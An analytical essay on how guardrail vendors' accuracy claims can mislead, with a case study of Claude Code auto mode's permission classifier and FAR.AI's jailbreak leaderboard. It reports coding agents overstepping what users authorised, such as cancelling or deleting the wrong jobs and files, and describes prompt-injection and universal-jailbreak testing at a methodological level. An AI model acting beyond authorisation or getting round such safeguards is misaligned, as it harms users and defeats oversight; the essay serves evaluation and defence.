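### How a true figure can flatter

A company can favour its own product by testing what that product does best. The harmful prompts in Alice's test include some meant to produce hate speech or misinformation, but Prompt Guard 2 looks only for attempts to override instructions. This may explain part of its low recall of 51%. The 17 categories in *CircleGuardBench* include cheating in exams, which many operators wouldn't ask a safety filter to block.

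Lakera promises never to train its guardrail directly on PINT's inputs. But some of those inputs come from the company's private collection of attacks, and if it trained the guardrail on other attacks from that collection, the test inputs would resemble the training data in style. In Fomin's experiments, a classifier's accuracy on one dataset was 25 points higher when it had trained on other items from that dataset. Still, Lakera has a good reason to keep the data private. It argues in *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* that developers have overfitted to the public datasets so much that 99% accuracy on one doesn't mean a product works as a defence.

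The choice of measure matters too. These are Alice's results:

| Product | F1 | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 86% | 89% | 83% | 5.4% |
| ProtectAI | 64% | 58% | 72% | 27.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 62% | 79% | 51% | 7.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 56% | 71% | 46% | 9.8% |
| Deepset | 56% | 40% | 96% | 77.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 41% | 84% | 27% | 2.8% |

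Johnston correctly credits Alice with the "highest" precision and F1 and a "low" false-positive rate, but Azure's false-positive rate was about half of Alice's, and Deepset had higher recall. Alice still looks like the best compromise on these data, since Azure caught only a third as many attacks and Deepset blocked most harmless prompts. Readers can check this because the company published every column.

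*CircleGuardBench* multiplies several F1 scores together, then cuts the result by up to 30% for slow models. In an invented example, a fast model scores 0.90 on two measures and the slowest acceptable model scores 0.98 on both. The fast model ends up with 0.81 and the slow one with 0.67. If the maximum penalty were 10%, the slow model would win with 0.86. White Circle chose the penalty, but a buyer who checks conversations overnight would have no reason to penalize slow models.

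Guardrails AI ranks hallucination detectors by score, and its own model leads by 76.6% to 75.2% while taking about six times as long as the runner-up. In its launch post, Guardrails AI (2025) tells buyers of interactive systems to prioritise speed, citing its own tool for spotting mentions of competitors, which is faster than larger companies' tools. Ranking by score and prioritising speed are both reasonable, but in each case the chosen measure favours the company's own product. Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released the data and code, so buyers can rank the tools differently.

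Comparing products by their best scores can favor those with more threshold settings. Fiddler's *2025 benchmarks report* gives its own groundedness model a "best F1" of 0.84, against 0.80 for Amazon's and 0.74 for Microsoft's. According to Fiddler, the two rivals offer only low, medium and high settings. If so, Fiddler could choose from many thresholds for its own model but only three for each rival. Fine adjustment does help customers, but a best-threshold score exaggerates the advantage. However, AWS's documentation describes a groundedness check for which the operator sets a numerical minimum, so Fiddler may have tested a different feature or grouped Amazon's scores into levels.

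Readers also need to know which version of a rival the company tested. Alice's main table lists "Llama Prompt Guard 2", but its table of results by language lists "Llama Guard 2", a different Meta model. This is probably a slip. The by-language table also omits Azure and covers only three of the 13 languages, so it can't support the claim that Alice scored highest in all 13.

Artificial Analysis shows how to report settings properly. It partnered with Nvidia, which makes guard models, but says it did the analysis independently. The models from Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba ran with their own templates. IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma take a policy from the operator, so the testers wrote one for each. The policy for ShieldGemma covered more than the four kinds of harm the model is advertised as detecting, and the testers admit this made its task broader. Artificial Analysis published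 every prompt, so anyone who thinks this was unfair can repeat the test with a different policy.

A vendor can make its product look better simply by leaving out its weaknesses. Enkrypt AI says that Microsoft's product struggles with larger workloads and that Amazon's needs better recall and speed, but lists no weakness in its own. It also claims that Amazon and Microsoft "focus narrowly on prompt injection", although Amazon's product has filters for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. Outsiders can't check the rest of the comparison because Enkrypt AI doesn't identify the test data.

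### The best of ten results

A company can exaggerate even when its results are real and its test is fair, by choosing which result to report. Suppose it tests ten versions of a guardrail, all with a true recall of 80%, each on a different sample of about 180 harmful prompts. Each measured recall has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Noise of this size is common. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* uses 400 items per task, about half of them harmful, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points for a recall near 80%.

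If the company publishes only the best result, the expected figure is:

expected best result = true value + *e*_k × standard error

Here *e*_k is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54, so the best result should be about 4.6 points too high, or 84.6%:

| Results to choose from | *e*_k | Expected exaggeration with 3 points of noise |
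|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

If a rival gets only one try, and also has a true recall of 80% and the same noise, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. The company's best version will therefore beat it 10 times out of 11, even though the products are equally good.

The exaggeration is smaller if all ten versions are tested on the same prompts, because an easy sample raises all their scores. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the exaggeration falls from 4.6 points to about 3.3. It can be larger if the company chooses among test sets that differ in difficulty by more than chance.

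Engineers can produce this effect without meaning to mislead anyone, because they think of the other nine versions as failed experiments. The fix is to run the chosen version once on new prompts and publish that result, along with the number of versions tried. In the example, the expected result would then be 80% again.

### A rival that blocked nearly everything

A company can also make its product look good by comparing it with a rival that works badly. *AgentTrust* presents a tool that checks an agent's actions against 170 rules before they run. Its developer, Chenglin Yang, releases it as open-source software and offers commercial licences. Yang tested it on 630 actions, of which 188 were harmless, 98 deserved a warning and 344 were dangerous:

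| System | Harmless actions not allowed | Dangerous actions missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 0.0% | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 3.2% | 1.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | 95.4% |

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails got 347 actions right, while blocking everything would have got 344 right. The result fits a filter that blocked all the dangerous actions and allowed three harmless ones. Some of the low score comes from the format, because a check that can only allow or block gets all 98 warnings wrong, but the format doesn't affect the 98.4%.

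In this test, NeMo sent each action to DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, with a prompt to judge whether it was safe. When Yang gave DeepSeek-V3 the actions directly, with a different prompt, it wrongly stopped about 6 of the 188 harmless ones, compared with 185 through NeMo. The model can do the task, so the problem must lie in the prompt, in what NeMo passed to the model, or in how the software read the answers. If the software had swapped yes and no, the dangerous actions would have got through. A rule that blocks every unreadable answer or a prompt to reject anything unlike ordinary chat could produce this pattern.

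Yang says the result is "not a tuning artifact" and blames NeMo's design, which is meant for moderating chatbots. But Yang also notes that NeMo has checks for tool calls, and the comparison used its check for user messages. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* warns that the example prompts for this kind of check need further evaluation and customisation. Yang wrote a custom prompt, but the paper neither prints it nor describes any attempt to improve it. A smaller benchmark that comes with the tool has 204 scenarios set aside for development, enough to notice that the rival, NeMo, blocked nearly everything.

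Yang's result has some support, since NeMo on default settings also flagged every prompt in Wavestone's test. But in BELLS, NeMo with a detailed prompt blocked only 18.9% of plain harmless requests. The 98.4% therefore applies to one configuration of NeMo, and beating it shows little more than that AgentTrust does better than a guardrail that blocks everything.

Yang's own tool had an advantage over its rivals because when one of the 630 actions revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. New rules can raise accuracy considerably. On the current version of the smaller benchmark, the tool's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 94.0% between two early releases, as the number of rules grew from 22 to 68.

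The paper claims that AgentTrust "dominates on every dimension" on the 630 actions, but its own table shows that AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-V3 alone. The paper also names Llama Guard as a rival but reports no results for it, because the service that hosts the model wasn't directly reachable from mainland China.

Readers can find most of these problems because Yang disclosed so much. Yang states that the 630 actions are not an unseen test, and the test code is public. Yang also reports that the component that tracks attacks over several steps made no measurable difference to accuracy, because the benchmarks contain only single actions.

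### IBM and an outside benchmark

A company can avoid many of these problems by using someone else's benchmark. IBM Research announced in 2025 that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez built from 40 datasets. IBM calls GuardBench the first independent benchmark for guardrails. IBM had no control over the test design, but it didn't say in the announcement who ran the models.

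The leaderboard's scores probably came from the Joint Research Centre, where Bassani works. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, a study in the centre's publications repository, evaluates 15 models, the same number as on the leaderboard. The results are in a dataset on Bassani's Hugging Face account. An IBM researcher also said the models did well on benchmarks that IBM hadn't tested them on. This isn't proof, because Bassani invites people to get in touch to submit results in the software's instructions, so a maker could have supplied some of the scores.

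IBM says that GuardBench measures how well models detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks, but the benchmark covers only harmful content. A buyer could mistake GuardBench results for evidence about the other two.

"Six of the top ten" also depends on how many models each company has on the list. IBM had several sizes and releases of the same guardrail, while a company with one excellent model could take only one place. The scores are more informative, since IBM's four best models scored 85% or 86% and the best model from any other company scored 82%.

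### What medicine shows about sponsorship

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review of 48 papers by the Cochrane Collaboration, a group known for systematic reviews. The review found that industry-sponsored studies reported more often than other studies that a drug or device worked, and found harms less often. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials and found much the same as earlier reviews.

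Industry-funded clinical trials seem to favour the sponsor's treatment less often when outside funders also contribute. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The funding may not have caused this difference, since companies may pay for the most promising trials themselves.

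Publishing a full protocol did not clearly make trials less likely to favour the sponsor. Of the trials with a full public protocol, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, a gap that could be due to chance. Only five of the 409 trials made their data available.

The closest parallel to a guardrail ranking is a trial that compares two drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examines 192 such trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The conclusions favoured the test drug in 49% of the trials and the comparison drug in 15%. Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. Nearly all the trials measured a substitute for what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks. Guardrail tests that count blocked prompts instead of harm prevented also measure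 a substitute.

*Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of missing trial results for that treatment, lists unsuitable comparators and selective reporting among the problems associated with industry sponsorship. A vendor-run ranking has the first of these problems if it compares the vendor's guardrail with a badly configured rival.

But we can't use the size of the effect in medicine to estimate how much guardrail makers exaggerate. Researchers can compare thousands of drug trials because most trial reports disclose funding and many trials measure similar things. There are far fewer guardrail rankings, and they use different prompts, settings and measures. Guardrail makers also often run the comparison themselves, while a drug company may fund a trial without running it.

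Many guardrail tests are easier to repeat than drug trials, which require patients and often take years. An outsider with the prompts and access to the products could rerun many of these guardrail tests in a day for a few dollars. Even a single rerun could help show whether a ranking depends on its publisher.

### Makers and critics both have interests

Vendors' tests are still worth reading, because vendors can use real traffic and often have attacks that outsiders have never seen. Lakera's database may bias its results, but it may also contain better attacks than any public set.

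Some makers also publish unfavorable results. Anthropic disclosed a 17% miss rate for one of its guardrails, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers published their model's poor results on the replies they had set aside. Such figures are more believable than a first-place ranking because the makers had little reason to invent or exaggerate them.

Critics of guardrail sellers can have commercial interests too. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* criticizes sellers' claims of 95–98% accuracy and compares their tests to "marking your own homework". It makes the good point that buyers who don't know how to attack a guardrail ask the seller for advice, so the seller also influences customer trials. But Mindgard sells security testing, and TechIntelPro's *Mindgard launches GuardBuster for AI guardrail testing* announces its product for checking guardrails, so the company gains customers if buyers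 distrust sellers' figures.

Mindgard says it has yet to see a guardrail that its adaptive attacks couldn't bypass, but it doesn't say how many it tested, which ones, or how long the attacks took. Its comparison of the situation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal goes too far as a general charge, because Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and changed how the engine ran. A guardrail maker that tunes its product to well-known benchmarks may mislead buyers, but the product doesn't necessarily detect tests and behave differently during them.

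Academic authors benefit from reporting a dramatic failure even if they have nothing to sell, because it attracts more attention than a modest one. For example, Young reported a 57-point fall for Qwen3Guard, but part of it came from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

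## One guardrail, five measurements: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

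Few guardrails have as many published measurements as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates, and the August announcement added a study with paid testers and a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently with their own benchmark, AmPermBench. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* covers an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2026.

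| Who ran it | Sample | Denominator | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 actions | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3–0.5% |
| Anthropic | Real dangerous actions from staff sessions | 52 actions | 17% missed | 9–30% |
| Anthropic, with testers hired through a research vendor | One dangerous command per tester | 1,053 commands | Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), people blocked 143 (13.6%) | 87–91% and 12–16% |
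| Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic | 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | 720 attempts per model | None succeeded | Up to 0.4% or up to 4% |
| Ji and colleagues | 128 ambiguous requests | 142 unsafe actions | 115 (81.0%) missed | 74–87% |
| Rehberger | Three versions of an attack, five runs each | 15 runs | 10 succeeded | Too few runs to say |

These failure rates range from 0% to 81%, but they don't contradict one another. The tests differ in whether they cover the agent's mistakes or hostile content, and in whether they measure the classifier or the whole product. Their cases also vary greatly in difficulty.

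### Mistakes by the agent: 17% or 81%?

The 17% and the 81% both concern an agent that tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else.

Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The sample is also small. If the classifier missed nine of the 52, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

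The classifier works in two stages, and their error rates show the drawback of adding the second. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, using written reasoning.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
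| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. It publishes both error rates for the same settings, so readers can see the price of the 0.4%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. That would make the interval above approximate, but repeated runs of the same 52 cases wouldn't narrow it much.)

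Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it could be a little too low, because Anthropic used the same test set to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier that were given different parts of the session. Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how it established that the 10,000 ordinary actions were harmless, or whether they include actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier. If half were such actions, the false-positive rate among the actions that the classifier checked would be 0.8%.

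Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But in a session in which the classifier checks 25 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is also about 10% (1 − 0.996^25). Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

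Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately difficult prompts to ask an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files in a simulated system. The prompts vary in how clearly they name the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. Each has a fixed list of items the agent may touch, and similar items it must leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 93 never reached the classifier because auto mode exempts some kinds of action to save time.

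| | Unsafe actions missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 that it didn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Users experience the end-to-end rate in the top row. The exemption explains only part of that rate, because the classifier also let through 70% of the unsafe actions it checked.

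AmPermBench's harder cases probably explain most of the remaining gap with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic examined the misses in its own test and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. AmPermBench concentrates on such cases, where the user's consent is unclear. Suppose the classifier misses 70% of these cases and 5% of others, and that 10 of Anthropic's 52 cases were unclear (the 5% and the 10 are invented). It would then miss about nine of the 52, or 17%. On a test made up entirely of unclear cases, the same classifier would miss 70%.

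Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that their result should not be extrapolated to everyday use. But they describe the 17% as a result on production traffic, which is slightly misleading because only the 0.4% comes from a sample of ordinary traffic.

Their benchmark has weaknesses of its own. They ran each prompt once with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 64%. The simulated systems probably also led the agent to take more unchecked actions than it would in ordinary work.

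The labels are another possible source of error, because a Claude model judged which actions were unsafe. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at the same rate of disagreement, the person would dispute about 30 of all 253 labels. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that the model had counted as dangerous misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

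Ji and colleagues also ran the 128 prompts with no permission checks, which few guardrail tests do. The agent completed 38 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. The gain came from restarting services, where the number rose from 14 to 19 out of 32, while it fell from 24 to 23 across the other tasks. With one run per prompt, a difference of four tasks could easily be luck, so the benchmark provides little evidence that auto mode helped overall with requests like these.

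### Is it better than a person clicking "approve"?

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people are poor at stopping dangerous commands. The company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it ran the tester study to find out how many dangerous ones people would catch. Each of the 1,053 testers worked on a coding task and saw one permission prompt in which a dangerous command had replaced the usual one. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

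Chance can't explain a difference this large. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so the difference would be highly significant under McNemar's test. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110. The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

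This is less certain to hold in real work. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous", so they were probably easier for the classifier than AmPermBench's cases. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many different commands there were. If there were only ten, missing one would bring auto mode's rate down to about 90%, and the interval of 87% to 91% would be much too narrow. The announcement also includes no false-positive rate for either side in this study.

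The study compares auto mode with people who approve nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". None of the five measurements includes careful reviewers, so they don't show how large the loss would be.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. But Anthropic doesn't say what share of manual and auto mode sessions its systems flagged. If, for example, they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common across all auto mode sessions (0.072%) than across all manual ones (0.063%). Users also choose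 their mode, so the two sets of sessions may involve different work.

### Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

The Trajectory Labs test covered an outside threat, prompt injection. An attack counted as successful if it led to harm such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic reports no successes in 720 attempts for three models in auto mode (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), but doesn't make clear whether the 720 attempts cover one model or all three.

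Each model faced 720 attempts, from ten runs of 72 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same test in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has success rates of 5.83% and 19.03%, which correspond to 42 and 137 of 720 attempts. The three Claude models together faced 2,160 attempts in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the upper bound on its true success rate would be about 0.4% by the rule of three. If every run of a scenario would turn out the same way, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is about 4%. The right bound should be somewhere between the two. Pooling the results for the three models doesn't lower it much, because they all faced the same scenarios.

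The zero is also very weak evidence about auto mode itself. With all permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of the attacks on the three Claude models succeeded, or 2 of 2,160. If that was the true rate and the attempts were independent, a second round of 2,160 attempts without auto mode would have had about a 14% chance of producing no successes. The models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, so the reviewer apparently stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked. The test, which Anthropic paid for, therefore gives clearer evidence that OpenAI's guardrail works than that Anthropic's does.

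Other results suggest that Claude's safeguards do matter against harder attacks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 3.70% in a prompt injection test without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. If both figures come from the same test, the safeguards made a real difference there. The Decoder also mentions a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

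Trajectory Labs' attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the systems tested. Anthropic had not seen the attacks, which guards against contamination, but the test doesn't show how auto mode would do against someone who studied it and kept trying.

Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs in his small samples, depending on the version. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that the attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so the zero and Rehberger's results can both be accurate. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed, and he paraphrased the rest of its reply as saying auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. That description is much more modest than the announcement's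 claim that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. However, the announcement also says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Simon Willison (2026) had responded to the announcement on his blog about three weeks before Rehberger's result. He accepted that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve everything, although he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted "more independent confirmation" of Anthropic's claims there. Rehberger's work only partly tests those claims. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack isn't a classic prompt injection, so it exposes a different weakness from the one Trajectory Labs measured.

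### Different systems under one name

The measurements also cover different versions of auto mode. Ji and colleagues had run their test by April 2026, and Trajectory Labs tested the version available on July 17. Between those tests or around the same time, Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks attacking it with synthetic cases. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement may or may not extend to AmPermBench's ambiguous requests, which contain no attack.

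Outsiders have trouble testing the classifier on its own, because Anthropic doesn't offer it as a product or release its source code. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, measured it inside Claude Code by instructing the agent to propose particular actions and recording the verdicts. Auto mode could be scored only on actions that the agent proposed, so its score rests on fewer cases than the other defences' scores. When the researchers put these instructions in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed all the actions, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for them.

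*Shall We Approve?* (2026) has a baseline called "Claude Code Auto Mode" that uses Anthropic's software and rules but an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results can't be compared with any of the figures above. An independent test of the current auto mode with its normal classifier would be more useful, and it needn't be expensive. Ji and colleagues have published their code, and running their 128 prompts in auto mode cost them $16.09 and took just over six hours.

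## Outside checks: disclosure, auditing and the law on accuracy claims

The testers of auto mode published enough detail for readers to reconcile their different results, but most guardrail claims come with much less. Fuller disclosure would let readers catch many of the errors described so far, and outside testers could catch some of the others. In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure it can't support risks action by a regulator.

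### What a published result should state

| What to state | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Whether the test covered the classifier, the model with its guardrail, or the whole product | High recall for a filter that never sees some of the traffic |
| Version and date | An old score for a product that has since changed |
| Settings, including those of any rival | A rival that blocks nearly everything because of a poor prompt |
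| Source of the test data, and any overlap with training data | A score that partly measures memory |
| Share of items that are harmful | Precision that will collapse in real traffic |
| Who or what labelled the items, under which policy, and how often labellers agreed | Harmless questions counted as harmful, or a judge that overlooks failures |
| Threshold, and how the company chose it | A best-threshold score that no customer could reproduce |
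| Both error rates, as counts | A filter that catches more only because it blocks more |
| Confidence intervals and the number of independent items | A lead that is luck, or repeated runs counted as new evidence |
| Who ran the test and who paid | A comparison that a seller designed |
| Versions tried and results left out | The best of ten results presented as typical |

A company can cover several rows at once by publishing how many harmful items its guardrail caught and missed, and how many harmless items it blocked and passed. Readers can then work out the share of items that were harmful, both error rates, precision and F1. If the items are independent, readers can also calculate the confidence intervals. A company that claims a reduction, as DoorDash did, also needs to give the failure rates with the guardrail off and on.

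The maker of the filter in the first worked example could disclose all of this in a short paragraph, such as this one with invented details: "We tested version 2.1 of the filter alone on March 3, on default settings with a threshold of 0.5. We took 1,000 prompts from customer logs that we had not used in training. Two people labelled each one under our policy, with a kappa of 0.67. The filter caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts (95% interval 71–87%) and blocked 45 of 900 harmless ones (3.8–6.6%). Our own staff ran the test. This was the best of three versions we tried on these prompts."

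Few companies would volunteer the last sentence, but readers need it to learn that the 80% is probably a little high, because the counts don't show this.

### What the reporting standards cover

The closest existing standard is STREAM, a checklist for reports on whether AI models have dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, a report should include the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the number of items, the grading method, the number of runs and some measure of uncertainty. If a model did the grading, the report should also state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.

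STREAM's summary checklist has no item for the false-positive rate, the threshold, the share of harmful items or who paid for the test. The first three omissions make sense for STREAM's purpose, because a test of whether a model knows how to make a toxin has no harmless requests to block by mistake. But a guardrail maker could complete the checklist without reporting how often its product blocks harmless requests.

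In other respects STREAM asks for more than the table above. A report should include an example test item, which would help readers judge the labels, as it did with Young's prompts. It should also state what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company wrote this down in advance. A company that has committed not to release a guardrail that misses more than 10% can't easily decide afterwards that 17% is acceptable.

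STREAM covers the quality of the reporting but not of the test itself. A company can disclose a great deal about a poor comparison, as Yang did for AgentTrust.

McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, write that companies' reports on their AI models frequently omit basic details of method. In one example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published biology benchmark but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't compare scores on the modified test with scores on the original unless the company documents the changes well. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about reports that give results only for models with safeguards already active, since a model may look much less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. The equivalent omission in a guardrail test is leaving out the run with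 the guardrail off.

NIST's 2026 draft advice on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The draft focuses on what models can do, but Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its statement that many of the practices also apply to robustness tests. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. Guidance on guardrails would be useful because NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's best-practice document, leaves out even automated tests of whether a model refuses.

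NIST released two more drafts during the summer. One proposes templates for public documents about datasets and models, with comments due by September 16, 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. The other, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations instead of relying on a general test. This method would suit a bank with its own policy on investment advice better than any public benchmark would. Comments on AI 200-2 are due by October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

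The documentation templates are voluntary, but under the draft, NIST considers a company's claim to conform to them valid only if the company's document or process meets the requirements. This gives buyers something definite to ask for, and a company that falsely claimed to conform could face the same legal trouble as one that gave a false accuracy figure.

### Four models, the same 1,500 attacks

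Disclosure helps readers judge a company's own test, and an independent test can go further by treating competing companies alike. The non-profit FAR.AI published one in July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Software randomly combined known techniques to make 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

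The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. They also estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
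|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the attacks on Grok and 46% of those on Gemini were universal, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. A test with random attacks alone would have made both models look far safer than they are against someone with experience. (The 385 attacks on Grok aren't 385 separate weaknesses, because they reuse the same techniques in different combinations.)

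Running every attack on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken 2.16 million trials. Timm and colleagues saved money by starting with eight requests per field and dropping any attack that worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 requests, and then on all 72 in the field. This method loses few good attacks, since one that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

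The grading probably loses more. Language models graded the replies, and Timm and colleagues checked the grades against human labels on 600 replies. The automated graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%:

(75 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3) ≈ 98%

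The miss rate must have been lower for the strongest attacks, since hundreds of them reached 75%. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

The graders' miss rate is harder to know for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks. The 600 replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from three models older than those in the table (Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5). Attacks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely worked, so their 200 replies probably contained few successes for the graders to miss. Fiedler's results suggest that error rates from one model can mislead when applied to another. A better check would use a small sample of the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replies that looked closest to success.

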